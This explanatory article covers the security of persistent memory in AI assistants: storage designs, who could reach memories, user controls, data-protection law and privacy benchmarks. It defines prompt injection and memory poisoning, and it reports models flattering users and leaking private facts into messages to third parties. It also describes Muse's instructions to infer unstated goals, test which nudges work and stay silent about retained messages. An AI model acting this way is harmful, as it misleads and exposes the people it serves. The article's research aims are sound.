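# Security of persistent personal memory in AI assistants

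## What assistants remember and who could reach it

Persistent personal memory lets an AI assistant carry information about a user from one conversation into later ones. For example, a user who mentions in March that she is vegetarian gets meatless recipes in June without repeating it. OpenAI announced memory for ChatGPT in February 2024, and Google, Microsoft and Meta followed over the next fifteen months with versions for Gemini, Copilot and Meta AI. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) traces this history through the companies' marketing. Anthropic's Claude and Meta's personal agent, Muse, also have the feature. Muse's memory design mostly affects whether memories stay with the right person.

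A user's memory store is everything the assistant keeps about that user after a conversation ends and can use in later ones. It includes dull details, such as a preferred layout for meeting notes, and may include things the user has told nobody else. Securing the store means, roughly, that the user can inspect and benefit from it while nobody else can read or write to it.

### How a memory travels

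An assistant carries information from one conversation to the next by storing text and adding it to later prompts. A prompt is the text the language model receives and uses to generate a reply. The model itself stays the same between conversations. Providers may also train later models on users' chats, but that is a slower and separate process.

This happens in a cycle of writing, retrieving and using. The software, often with the model's help, selects something from a conversation and writes it down, typically as a short sentence about the user. When the user comes back with a new question, the software fetches stored sentences and places them in the prompt along with it. The model then answers the whole block. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, a set of tests for badly used memories, put the simplest version into a formula. If *M* is the set of stored statements about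 a user and *q* is the new question, the prompt *p* is

*p* = [*M* ‖ *q*]

where ‖ means joining the texts end to end. In words: prompt = memories + question. Every stored statement goes in every time. An invented case with two memories takes three lines:

> Memory: the user is vegetarian.
>
> Memory: the user has a job interview on Tuesday.
>
> Question: what should I cook tonight?

The model needs the first line to answer the third. The second line is included even though the answer doesn't require it, and if someone other than the user typed the question, it would be available to them too.

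Years of chats are too long to fit into a prompt, or too expensive to include, so a second version retrieves only the *k* memories closest to the question. Software converts each memory and the question into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It then scores how close each memory is to the question, usually by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, and passes the *k* highest-scoring memories to the model. In the example, setting *k* = 1 leaves out the job interview, and the model receives two lines.

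Retrieval of this sort protects privacy only slightly. Pulipaka and colleagues tried a variant that retrieves every memory above a minimum similarity score, rather than a fixed number. As they raised the minimum from 0 to 60%, the rate at which irrelevant memories distorted an answer fell from 50% to zero, but the rate at which models failed to make full use of a memory they needed rose from 20% to 97%. At 60%, the assistant avoided irrelevant memories because it had nearly stopped using memories at all. The researchers had searched for questions that trip models up, so these rates don't describe everyday use. This kind of retrieval also selects memories by similarity in meaning without checking permission, so a question about health will fetch health memories whoever asks it.

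It is not entirely clear which version the large assistants run. Pulipaka and colleagues, relying on hidden instructions that outsiders had extracted from the products, say that assistants usually start each conversation with a fixed set of memories. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* describes a more selective process, in which ChatGPT looks for relevant context when that is likely to improve the response. The two descriptions could apply to different parts of the same product. Pulipaka and colleagues also report that ChatGPT can write a memory after any message, and Claude at the end of a session.

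### Kinds of memory

Saved memories, the simplest kind, are separate short notes about the user that the assistant writes on request or by its own choice. The user can open a list of them. ChatGPT stores these notes apart from the chats, so a note can remain after the conversation it came from is gone.

Chat-history memory has no such list. The assistant draws on past conversations without writing a separate note, and the information it uses can change from week to week. OpenAI sets no separate storage limit on what ChatGPT can reference this way.

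A memory summary is a profile of the user that the system writes and updates in the background from chats and other sources. Because users can read and correct the summary, they can easily mistake it for the memory store itself. OpenAI describes it only as a high-level view that may omit details. One audit of five assistants has tested how much users can see and delete.

Agents, meaning assistants that carry out long tasks with tools, often keep memory files. Anthropic offers software developers a ready-made version, described in *Memory tool*. Claude checks a directory of files before it starts a task, opens the ones it needs and records what it learns as it works. Claude only requests these operations, and the developer's application carries them out on storage the developer controls. The developer is therefore also responsible for confining every request to the memory directory, limiting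 file sizes and deleting files that haven't been accessed in a long time. Anthropic notes that Claude usually refuses to write sensitive information into these files, and recommends a separate filter for anyone who wants a stronger guarantee.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, stores its notes on the user's own computer, so their security depends largely on how secure that computer is. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes an "auto memory", on by default, in which the agent saves debugging insights, work habits and preferences to a local folder. The agent loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of these notes at the start of each session.

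Connected sources are the least like memory in the ordinary sense. A connector lets an assistant read from or act in another service, such as email, and OpenAI counts content from connected apps like Gmail among the sources ChatGPT's memory can use. For security, a connected mailbox differs little from ordinary memory, because the assistant can bring an old email into a new conversation, and any stranger can put text into the mailbox by sending a message.

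Memories can also leave the assistant. ChatGPT may use remembered details to phrase a web search, for instance by adding the user's location or diet to a query about restaurants, which sends those details to a search service. In March 2026 Google released a tool for moving memories from other assistants into Gemini. According to Gaertner, the user copies a request into the old assistant and pastes the resulting "memory log" into the new one. He observes that such a log records "less what you said than what a system decided you meant". The tool relies on the old assistant writing out much of its memory store on one page, which it will do for anyone who can type into the account.

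### ChatGPT's three designs

ChatGPT has had three memory designs in a little over two years, and they are better documented than any rival's. The first was a list of saved memories, which OpenAI began testing in February 2024 and launched that April. OpenAI's announcement, *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), said users could ask ChatGPT to remember something specific or let it pick up details itself. OpenAI also promised to steer ChatGPT away from remembering sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user explicitly asked.

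In *Dreaming*, the post that introduced the current system, OpenAI later compared this design to talking to someone who took a few notes and forgot the rest. The notes also went out of date, so a user who once asked for a dinner tip in Singapore might still get recommendations for Singapore restaurants long after flying home.

The second design arrived on 10 April 2025, first for paying users, and added chat-history memory to the list. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, thought the change made a huge difference to how ChatGPT works, because ChatGPT could now behave as if it recalled earlier conversations. Free users got a lighter version in June. Chat-history memory relied on the first form of what OpenAI calls dreaming, a background process that goes through many conversations and builds a current picture of the user.

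In June 2026 OpenAI made dreaming the basis of the whole system. The new version writes a memory summary in prose, under headings such as work, hobbies and travel. It revises the text as time passes, so that "you're going to Singapore in July" becomes "you went to Singapore in July 2026". Users can switch back to the old list where that option is available. OpenAI had cut the computing needed to serve free users to about a fifth, so it could plan to extend the system to them too.

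OpenAI tested the three designs on questions that an assistant can answer well only if it recalls a fact about the user. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports success rates of 41.5% for the 2024 design, 67.9% for 2025 and 82.8% for 2026. The score for following a user's preferences rose from 31.4% to 71.3%, and the score for keeping memories up to date rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1%.

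The company ran all three tests on its own product. The tests give credit for using memory but don't penalize the assistant for bringing up a memory in the wrong conversation or in front of the wrong person. Doubled recall helps the user, but it also helps anyone else who uses the account.

The change of design also matters for security because it can make false facts harder to remove. In the first system, the user could find a false fact in a list and delete it, but in the third it may be part of a text that the system keeps rewriting. Such summaries and inferences are derived data, as are search indexes and trained model weights, and it is much less clear how deleting the original affects them.

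### What 2,050 entries contained

The best data on the first design fits badly with OpenAI's account that saved memories "relied on strong cues", such as an instruction to remember. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 memory entries from real ChatGPT users. The study's 80 participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They had obtained their ChatGPT data through the right of access in the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and donated it to the study. Each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. Fifty-eight were male, and most of the group lived in Western Europe or the United States. Sixty-five participants had memory entries, with an average of about 32 each.

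ChatGPT had written 96% of the entries without a detected request. The researchers searched the message that triggered each entry for terms like "remember", "note that", "save" and "forget", and found them in 84 cases. This search can count messages that aren't requests, since someone who writes "save" may be talking about money. It also misses requests phrased in other words, and might miss requests in other languages, because the terms the paper lists are English and 48 of the 80 donors lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain. Still, the errors would have to be very large for unrequested entries to be a minority. Tech Times UK (2026), in *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes*, rightly adds that the figure does not show that users lacked controls or that OpenAI broke its own policies. OpenAI had said from the start that ChatGPT could pick up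 details on its own.

Dash and colleagues report that 28% of entries contained personal data as the GDPR defines it, and 7% contained data from the categories the law specially protects, such as health or religion. Among participants, 54% had at least one specially protected item in memory, and 35% had something about their health. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled the entries. When two of the researchers labelled 100 entries by hand, they agreed with each other 88% of the time and with the model only 74% of the time, so the 28% could easily be off by several points.

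The protected entries seem to conflict with OpenAI's 2024 promise. They make up seven percent of the 2,050 entries, or about 143. Only 84 entries of any kind followed a detected request, so even if all 84 were protected entries, about sixty protected entries would remain with no detected request.

The most quoted figure is that 52% of entries held psychological content, but that covers a broad range of material. The researchers used seven categories from psychology, including emotions, beliefs and intentions, and human and machine labels agreed closely (93%). However, 73% of the psychological entries fell under "desires", which includes ordinary preferences and goals. One of the paper's examples of a psychological memory is that a user described their hair as looking like a basket of bananas. Other entries were more sensitive, such as one recording that the user had been feeling lonely despite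 having friends and family, and another recording a fear of failure over career decisions. A store can hold both kinds of entry, and the 52% figure does not separate them.

GPT-4o, used here as a judge with access to the user's history, rated 77% of the entries as stated or paraphrased from what the user had written, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. A user who asked for bands like Nirvana acquired the memory "User likes Nirvana", which is a fair guess but not something the request stated. The paper's better-known figure, that 84% of memories are directly grounded in what users said, is based on word overlap with text that includes earlier memories. The overlap with the triggering message alone was 47%.

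These findings concern saved memories, the oldest of the three designs. A background process that writes a whole profile could infer more about a user than a tool that saves single notes, but the study did not measure whether it does.

### Prompt injection

ChatGPT had taken some of the entries that the judge rated as unsupported from a file that the user had uploaded and the judge did not receive. Such a file can be written by someone other than the user. The model receives the user's request, the stored memories and the contents of any file, email or web page as one run of text, with no reliable way to tell which parts have the authority to instruct it. Prompt injection is text from an outside source that a model treats as an instruction. For example, a user asks for a summary of a web page that contains an instruction aimed at the assistant, and the assistant follows it. If the assistant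 has no memory, the instruction stops affecting its answers when the conversation ends. In memory poisoning, an assistant with memory saves a false fact or a standing instruction from such a source, and the entry then appears in later prompts like any other note about the user. Memory extraction is getting stored memories out to someone who should not have them. Ways to do this include prompt injection and asking the assistant from inside the user's account.

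### Who might obtain the memories

The people and organisations who could reach a memory store start with very different levels of access, and several need no technical skill.

| Party | How they could come to the memories |
|---|---|
| The provider | It runs the service and, for assistants like ChatGPT, holds the store |
| Other users | A fault lets one account's memories reach another, or people share a workspace |
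| Authors of web pages and documents | The assistant reads their text and treats part of it as an instruction |
| Makers of tools | Their connector or application handles the user's data, or stores an agent's memory files |
| Thieves | They take a password, an unlocked phone or a laptop, or break into the provider |
| People sharing an account | They open the assistant and ask |
| Heirs | They inherit a device, know a password or make a claim on the estate |
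| Buyers | They acquire the provider, or its user data |
| Courts | They order the provider or the user to hand over records |

The provider's access depends partly on settings. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the user leaves the relevant option on, but by default it does not do so for business customers. Tool makers' access varies more. OpenAI said in 2024 that people who build custom versions of ChatGPT would not see users' memories, whereas a developer who uses Anthropic's memory tool holds the memory files. An employer's workspace administrators can manage some of ChatGPT's memory settings, as can the parent of a teenager with a linked account, but this does not necessarily let them read the memories.

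A defence that works against one of these parties can be useless against another. Encryption that the provider cannot undo would leave it with little to hand over to a court, but would not stop a husband who knows the passcode to his wife's phone. Strict separation between accounts stops neither him nor the author of a web page that the user opened herself.

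## The case for user controls and separate accounts

The companies behind the large assistants mostly protect memory the way they protect email or photos. It belongs to an account, and the account holder controls it. In the clearest case, Microsoft stores the memories of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace version of Copilot, in a hidden folder of the user's Exchange mailbox, under the same encryption and access rules as the mail.

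Supporters of this approach consider a memory store secure enough if no other account can reach it and its owner can read it, correct it, turn it off and keep a conversation out of it. They trust the provider with the data. OpenAI, for example, allows a limited number of staff and contractors to read user content for purposes such as investigating abuse, handling legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, improving its models. It logs every access.

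### What users can control

Memory is usually on by default. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* says it is on by default for individual users but off for workplaces, where an owner has to enable it. Google also left the setting on when it extended Gemini's memory of past chats to all users in Canada in 2026, and its *Use past chats to get more personalized responses* gives more relevant responses as the reason. The best evidence for Microsoft's personal Copilot is weak. *Enable or Disable Copilot Personalization and Memory*, a guide on a Windows users' forum, lists memory as on by default in an earlier version of the app.

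Users more often have a real choice about connected sources. Gemini users pick which Google services to connect, such as Gmail, Photos or YouTube, through a feature called Personal Intelligence. At launch, Google disconnected Workspace and Photos for people who had linked them earlier, so they had to decide again. Once a user has connected a service, though, personalization is on in every new chat unless the user turns it off for that chat.

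Claude offers the fullest view of what it stores, at least by Anthropic's description. Everything it remembers appears as a list of short files sorted by topic, and the user can read, edit or delete each one. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude doesn't store sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics by default. If a user allows them, a notice appears each time Claude saves one. Claude doesn't save government ID numbers, criminal history or immigration status even if the user asks it to.

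ChatGPT's display is less complete. Besides the memory summary, ChatGPT may show "Sources" below an answer, such as the past chat, file or email that shaped it, but OpenAI warns that these may not include every factor. OpenAI also leaves it largely to users to manage sensitive information. On its current help page, it says that such information can appear in memory if users share it, and advises them to review their settings. In 2024, the company had promised to steer ChatGPT away from remembering sensitive information.

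ChatGPT and Claude can both confine memory to one project. If a user discusses a lawsuit in a ChatGPT project with project-only memory, ChatGPT won't bring it up in chats outside the project, and chats inside the project can't draw on outside conversations. Claude gives every project its own memory space. The separation between products is weaker. Anthropic's memory covers both ordinary chats and Cowork, its agent for office tasks, when Cowork runs in the cloud, and TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork* says users can't keep it on in one and off in the other. Microsoft can use Copilot chats to personalize Bing, Edge and MSN, though users can stop the sharing with one switch in Copilot.

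Users can easily misunderstand temporary chats. ChatGPT's temporary chats add nothing to memory, but they can still use existing memories unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" before starting. OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Claude's equivalent is called an incognito chat. According to Anthropic's *Use incognito chats*, the company keeps these chats for 30 days by default and does not use them for training. When Android Authority described Gemini's temporary chats in August 2025, they lasted up to 72 hours and did not support personalized responses or connected apps.

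Meta's agent Muse is meant to act for the user over days or weeks. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) promises each person a separate virtual machine, a choice of which apps Muse can reach, a record of everything it has done or plans to do, and the ability to tell it to "forget" particular things. Users can also open the files in which Muse keeps its notes.

| Assistant and date | On by default? | What the user can view | Ways to narrow it | Chat that adds nothing to memory |
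|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, October 2026 | Not stated for personal accounts | Memory summary or saved memories; some sources | Project-only memory | Temporary chat |
| Claude, August 2026 | Yes for individuals, no for workplaces | List of topics, complete according to Anthropic | Separate memory for each project; sensitive topics off | Incognito chat |
| Gemini, March 2026 unless dated | Past chats yes (Canada, 2026); connected apps no | Memory summary (October 2026) | Choice of apps; off switch in each chat | Temporary chat (August 2025) |
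| Copilot, personal, August 2026 | Yes in an earlier version | List of saved memories | Off switch for sharing with Bing, Edge and MSN | None listed |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, May 2026 | Yes | Saved memories | Separate switches for saved memories and chat history | Temporary chat, which administrators can search |
| Muse, September to October 2026 | Built in; no off switch listed | Files that Muse writes | Choice of apps and level of access | None listed |

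"None listed" means that the company's own description of its controls doesn't mention one.

### What administrators control

At work, administrators share control of an employee's account. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, they can switch memory off, and they can search, export and delete what it holds about an employee. They can't restrict what kinds of information it saves, and the deletion schedules they set for chats don't apply to memory.

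Anthropic says on a help page that workplace owners can't view or edit a user's individual memories, but also that administrators can export all memory along with conversation histories. Presumably the first statement describes the settings screen and the second describes the export tool, but an employee who read only the first would wrongly conclude that their employer can't see their memories.

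OpenAI's *Memory FAQ (Business Version)* states that memories belong to an individual account and that a user can't transfer them to a colleague, even in the same workspace. But an employee who accepts an invitation to a ChatGPT Business workspace can choose to merge her personal account into it. This moves her memories into her employer's workspace, though they stay tied to one account, and she can't undo the merger.

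Both companies are more cautious where the law is strict. OpenAI turns its newest memory system off by default in healthcare and other regulated workspaces, and tells customers who use it not to enter protected health information. Anthropic doesn't offer memory to organisations with agreements under HIPAA, the US health privacy law. This may reflect unfinished compliance work rather than a judgement that the controls are too weak, but neither company yet relies on those controls for patient records.

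### Why this might be enough

Together, the companies' pages support a fairly strong case, though no company sets out all of it in one place. The case begins with the usefulness of memory. OpenAI's *Dreaming* gives the example of a diver who asks what to buy so that the flash will work automatically with "my underwater photography setup". Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general shopping checklist, and the user has to work out what is compatible. With memory, it has the details of the camera, the housing and both kinds of flash, so it names the right part for each flash and warns that probably no single part will work with both. The user would otherwise have to type all these details out again, and might not know which ones mattered.

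A rule that assistants may save only what users ask them to save would lose much of this. OpenAI's own tests give a rough idea of the loss: ChatGPT's score for following preferences more than doubled between the 2024 list of notes and the 2026 system. Most of the gain had come by 2025, when OpenAI added background memory alongside the list and the score reached 55.3%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory*. Dash and colleagues found that ChatGPT had written nearly all the entries in the 2024 design without being asked, so a system that saved only on request might score even lower. Other parts of ChatGPT may also have improved over the same two years, so memory may not account for the whole gain.

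Some restrictions take away less of memory's usefulness. Anthropic applies a fairly heavy one by leaving sensitive topics out unless the user opts in, and it still presents memory as a major benefit. It defends the opt-in on the grounds that some people find it useful to store information that others consider sensitive, which is a good argument for user choice in general. Someone with a gluten allergy, for example, may be glad to have it remembered when she plans the week's meals. A ban on storing health information would protect people who never wanted it stored, but she would lose that help.

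Providers can also argue that memory adds little new risk, because it mostly repeats chats that anyone who breaks into the account can read anyway. Most entries in the donated ChatGPT data did restate what the user had written, but the rest were inferences of varying quality, which may appear nowhere in the chats. A memory summary also spares an intruder from reading several hundred conversations. The argument is weakest when an attacker wants to plant false information rather than steal data, because a false sentence in memory can shape answers for months, whereas with memory off, an old chat has no effect until somebody opens it.

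Users can also turn memory off if they dislike it, or switch providers if they distrust the company, which gives providers a commercial reason to protect users' data. In *Meta's new motto*, an article for Axios, Fried (2026) calls Meta's new emphasis on privacy an acknowledgment that an assistant is of little use to people who won't trust it with their email, finances and health data.

But users often leave settings at their defaults, and one decision can cover more than they had in mind. In June 2026 Android Authority reported that Google had added memory to Gemini Live, the spoken version of Gemini, and had turned it on automatically for anyone already using Personal Intelligence. Those users had agreed to personalization in general, but it is less clear that they had agreed to it in spoken conversations that other people might overhear.

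### Whether users know what is there

A control helps only if the user knows there is something to control and the control does what its label suggests. Meta's Muse agent has become the main test of these conditions. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) analysed the agent's internal instructions and found that they tell it to update its files every hour on the user and on people who appear in the user's chats, messages and emails. The files cover how people met, what they have argued about, and the "tensions and alliances" in a social group. The instructions also tell Muse to infer goals the user has "not said out loud" and to work out which sorts of nudges succeed. Meta did not dispute these findings.

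The instructions show what Muse is meant to write, which may be more than it writes about a typical user. But few people who ask an assistant to order groceries would expect it to keep a file on their friends' quarrels, so most would have no reason to look for one.

Meta replies that users stay in control because they decide how much access Muse gets and can always tell it to forget something. David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs added that the company wants people to be able to see the files Muse writes while working out how to serve them. This reply has some force. TIME could describe the instructions because they are in files that any user can open, and most companies don't offer that much access. But the magazine doubts that most users know the files exist, and files that users have to look up themselves mainly serve people who are already suspicious.

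TIME's finding about "forget" is harder to answer. The command doesn't necessarily erase the message in which the user shared the information, and Muse is instructed not to mention that the message may remain visible. Meta isn't hiding the message, since the user can still scroll up and see it, but the instruction discourages the explanation a user would need to finish removing the information. Users also have to find the training setting themselves. Fried notes that Meta trains its models on Muse conversations unless the user turns this off.

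The account model also doesn't protect people without an account. If a woman's friend uses Muse, the friend's files may contain information about her that she can't inspect, correct or delete. Meta describes this as information about others that the user chooses to share, but that description fits poorly when Muse happened to read the information in an email. People have always written about their friends in diaries and letters, and nobody thinks the friends should be able to delete what was written, but Muse updates its files every hour from the user's inbox.

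### Four claims that evidence could overturn

The providers' view depends on facts about how the products behave, so outsiders can check it. It makes at least four claims.

1. The display is adequate. Whatever an assistant can use about a user should appear somewhere the user is likely to look. An auditor can tell an assistant some invented facts and compare what it later uses with what it shows. OpenAI already concedes that the memory summary is incomplete, so for ChatGPT the claim holds only if the other screens, or a direct question to the assistant, fill the gaps.

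2. Deletion works. Once the user has followed the provider's instructions, the information should stop affecting answers. The instructions also have to be ones that people will follow, and both Google and Microsoft describe complete removal as a job with two steps.

3. Accounts are separate. No memory should reach another person's assistant through a fault or a shared feature. A single confirmed leak would refute the claim in its absolute form, though a rare and quickly repaired fault would matter much less than a design that mixes users' data.

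4. Users can notice planted memories. Microsoft shows the words "Memory updated" when Copilot saves a preference, which gives an attentive user a chance to catch a false entry. Administrators have less to go on, since Microsoft 365 keeps no audit log of memory actions and Anthropic doesn't log individual members' edits. The claim fails if people routinely ignore such notices, or if an assistant can take in a false memory without showing one.

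## The case for storing less and controlling each use

Privacy scholars, data protection authorities and many security researchers think that user controls leave users with work that providers should do. To protect themselves with settings, users have to know that the memory list exists, read entries that the assistant mostly wrote unprompted, and guess which will cause trouble later. Supporters of stricter limits want assistants to collect less information, delete it sooner, and check each use of a memory against the purpose the user shared it for.

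Critics of the account model also count more things as failures. They argue that an assistant can harm its own user by bringing up a true memory in the wrong context, even when no outsider is involved. The account model treats a memory as safe as long as it stays within its owner's account.

### Contextual integrity

Much of this view rests on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. She argued that information should move only in ways that fit the setting in which someone shared it. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) explains that the theory does not simply divide facts into public and private, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on the roles of the people involved, the purpose and the norms that apply.

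Suppose a woman asks her assistant about the side effects of her epilepsy medication. A month later, she asks it to write to her manager requesting an extra week for a report, and the draft explains that she is adjusting to a new dose. She mentioned the medication to get medical information, but the draft would reveal it to her manager to explain a late report. This can happen even when nobody has broken into her account and every setting works as described. A rule that simply marked the fact "private" would also block messages she wants to send, such as one telling her pharmacist about the new dose.

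She can delete the line when she reads the draft, but she is more likely to miss it when she is in a hurry, and she has no chance to catch it when an agent sends the message itself. A message may also reveal private information without stating it. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (Lin, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a scheduling assistant that uses a remembered medical restriction to propose an appointment. The booking service receives only the chosen time, but that time depends on the restriction and might hint at it.

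### What data protection law asks for

The GDPR makes part of this approach a legal duty. Under purpose limitation, an organisation must collect personal data for specified purposes and not reuse it in incompatible ways. Data minimisation requires the data to be "adequate, relevant, and limited to what is necessary" for those purposes, in the UK wording quoted by the legal blog Inside Privacy. Under storage limitation, the organisation may keep the data in identifiable form only as long as those purposes require.

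The principle of storage limitation counts against ChatGPT's practice of rewriting a note about an upcoming trip once the trip is over. Under this principle, the rewritten note should be deleted if the only reason to keep it is that it might be useful later.

These duties apply to saved memories much as they do to any customer database. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, a guide for companies, Loomba and Leong (2026) note that an application usually stores memories where it can search them and link them to a person, unlike what a model learns in training. They add that the GDPR also requires accuracy, which is difficult for a system that infers facts about its users. If a user with a gluten allergy asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake, the assistant might conclude that the user no longer has the allergy. In California, such inferences can themselves count as personal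 information.

Regulators began to address agent memory in some detail in 2026. The fullest guidance is *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD). It tells organisations to store only the minimum an agent needs, set strict retention periods and delete unused entries. It also tells them to separate memories by purpose, so that an agent cannot access a password supplied for one job while doing another. Organisations can further divide memory by case and by user. AEPD also suggests letting users switch off persistent memory, which it notes is different from telling the model to ignore what it has stored.

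The UK regulator, the ICO, warned in January 2026 that organisations may define an agent's purposes too broadly. Broad purposes are probably the greatest weakness of minimisation as a rule for assistants, because if the purpose is to help the user with anything, almost any fact could be necessary and the rule excludes very little. In a July note written with France's AI and Digital Council, the French authority, CNIL (2026), wrote that agents need detailed, constantly updated knowledge of the user to work. CNIL acknowledged that this strains the GDPR's principles but still considers them essential. According to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, the note recommends separating memory by agent and by type of processing.

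None of these documents settles whether a consumer assistant breaks the law. The French note isn't binding, the ICO calls its report early thoughts, and the AEPD's guide excludes domestic use of agents. The legal paper *Memory as cookies?* argues that the EU's cookie rule covers memory kept on the user's own device, which would generally mean asking for consent unless the storage is strictly necessary for a service the user requested.

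### Memories in the wrong place

Pulipaka and colleagues built PersistBench to test how often models misuse memories when nobody is attacking them. It has 500 test cases, each with a question and between 4 and 16 invented memories. In 200 cases, some memories come from a part of the user's life unrelated to the question. In another 200, the memories record a belief or self-image that might lead the model to flatter the user. The remaining 100 check whether models can still use a memory when they need one.

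A model failed a case in the first two groups if any of its three answers showed the fault. Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 53% for irrelevant memories and 97.8% for flattery. Failure rates for irrelevant memories ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a reasoning version of Qwen3-235B, but even GPT-5.2 failed 59% of the flattery cases. Flattery could matter a good deal to someone who once described himself as a gifted investor and now wants an honest opinion of a risky plan.

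PersistBench's cases are deliberately hard, so its control experiments are more informative than its failure rates. Swapping memories at random between cases reduced failures from irrelevant memories by a factor of between 2 and 12, so the particular memories were causing most of them. Turning memory off also reduced flattery substantially, though models still flattered people without it.

PersistBench measures distorted answers to the user, but the woman with epilepsy had a problem with a message to someone else. *CIMemories*, by Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues at Meta (2025), tested that situation directly. The researchers invented ten people, each with about 147 facts on subjects such as health, money, housing and legal trouble. They gave a model all of one person's memories and asked it to write messages to recipients such as a landlord or a loan officer, with about 46 tasks per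 person.

GPT-5 labelled which facts belonged in each message from the standpoint of three people: one who distrusts organisations with personal data, one who weighs risks and benefits, and one who is unconcerned. The scoring covered only the facts on which all three agreed. On average, a task needed about 7 facts, and about 84 had to be left out.

Completeness is the share of needed facts that a message included. The violation rate is the share of facts that a model revealed at least once where they didn't belong, across all the tasks and five attempts at each. This counts a leak even if it happens only once, so small risks add up. If a fact has probability *p* of slipping into any one message, and the messages are independent, the probability that it slips out at least once in *n* messages is

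1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at half a percent and *n* at 40, that comes to 18%.

| Model | Facts revealed where they didn't belong | Needed facts included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.4% | 54.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9% | 46.6% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

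GPT-5 rarely leaked much in any single message. With one attempt at each task, its violation rate rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40. Five attempts at each task raised the rate to 25.1%, because the model leaked different facts each time it repeated a task.

Some of the leaks were plainly bad. In the published examples from GPT-5 and Qwen-3 32B, a message to a human resources department included a divorce case number, and one to a university's financial aid office mentioned a higher dose of blood pressure medication. More often, the models chose the right subject but disclosed too much about it. GPT-5 gave the financial aid office 81.7% of the financial facts it needed and 14.3% of those it didn't need.

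The test is harsher than ordinary use in one respect, because its invented people had about 147 detailed facts in memory, while the real ChatGPT users who donated data to Dash and colleagues had about 32 entries each. GPT-5 also wrote the labels on which it was tested, which may have raised its score. But one experiment supports storing less quite directly. When the researchers kept the number of needed facts constant and added facts that didn't belong, GPT-5 leaked more and its messages became no more complete.

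### Harmless records that combine

An assistant can also reveal a private fact that appears in none of its memories. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an assistant to note the date of an appointment. In another session he mentions the code of the programme he booked, and the assistant later sees a public directory that lists the code as a counselling programme at a named clinic. None of these records is sensitive on its own, but together they show that he will be in counselling at that clinic on that date. The assistant might then mention the counselling when he asks for a packing list.

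Yang and colleagues built 288 invented cases of this kind into a benchmark called MemJoin. They used AI models to check that the full history revealed the private fact and that no single session did. Six memory systems then processed the sessions in order and passed at most five records to Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, along with an ordinary task. Its instructions were not to volunteer private facts the task didn't need. The model tried each task three times. A case counted as a disclosure if at least two answers linked the right person to the service, the place and the date.

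The model disclosed the private fact in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system. It never disclosed the fact when it had no history, and did so in 22.9% of cases when it had every session word for word. Memory systems therefore led to fewer disclosures than the full history did, partly because they lost or left out some of the clues. When the model received every stored record instead of up to five, disclosures rose for all six systems. For one system, SimpleMem, they rose from 9.4% to 17.7%.

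Another control replaced only the names and identifiers that linked records to each other, and left the service, place and date visible. In 207 cases, this cut disclosures from 15.0% to 1.9% for a system called MemGPT, and from 16.4% to 7.7% for one called A-Mem. The danger therefore came largely from the links between records, which a search for sensitive words in each record would miss.

This result suggests that refusing to save sensitive topics, as Claude does by default, may not solve the problem. A date and a programme code aren't considered sensitive, and when the assistant saves them it can't predict what it will later read that could be combined with them. Short retention periods look more promising, since a deleted record can't be combined with a new one.

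Yang and colleagues tested seven fairly small models and involved no real users. It is hard to predict how the models behind commercial assistants would do, because they are better at connecting clues but may also be better at withholding information when they should.

### What restrictions cost

Providers can object that restrictions make memory less useful, and the same experiments partly support this. GPT-4o leaked the least in CIMemories but also included the fewest needed facts. In PersistBench, it failed 53% of the cases in which it should have used a memory. When Mireshghallah and colleagues gave GPT-5 stricter privacy instructions, it leaked less but left out more of what the recipient needed. Pulipaka and colleagues had a separate model choose which memories to pass on. This cut intrusions from 50% to 31% but raised failures to use a helpful memory from 19% to 27%, and flattery hardly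 changed.

MemJoin found larger drops in task completion. Masking personal details stopped disclosures for A-Mem but cut the completion rate from 20.2% to 5.2%. Passing on a single record also stopped them, but completion fell from 20.1% to 13.2%, about the same as with no memory. Completion was low throughout, at 18.1% even with the full history, so these figures are a rough guide to what a user would lose.

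A more basic objection is that checking each use requires judging the context, which models did badly in the experiments. Training might fix this, but the evidence is mixed. Schneier (2026), in *LLMs and Contextual Integrity*, pointed to a method that trains models to reason about what they may share for a given task. Its developers used only 700 synthetic examples and reported far fewer inappropriate disclosures with no loss of task performance.

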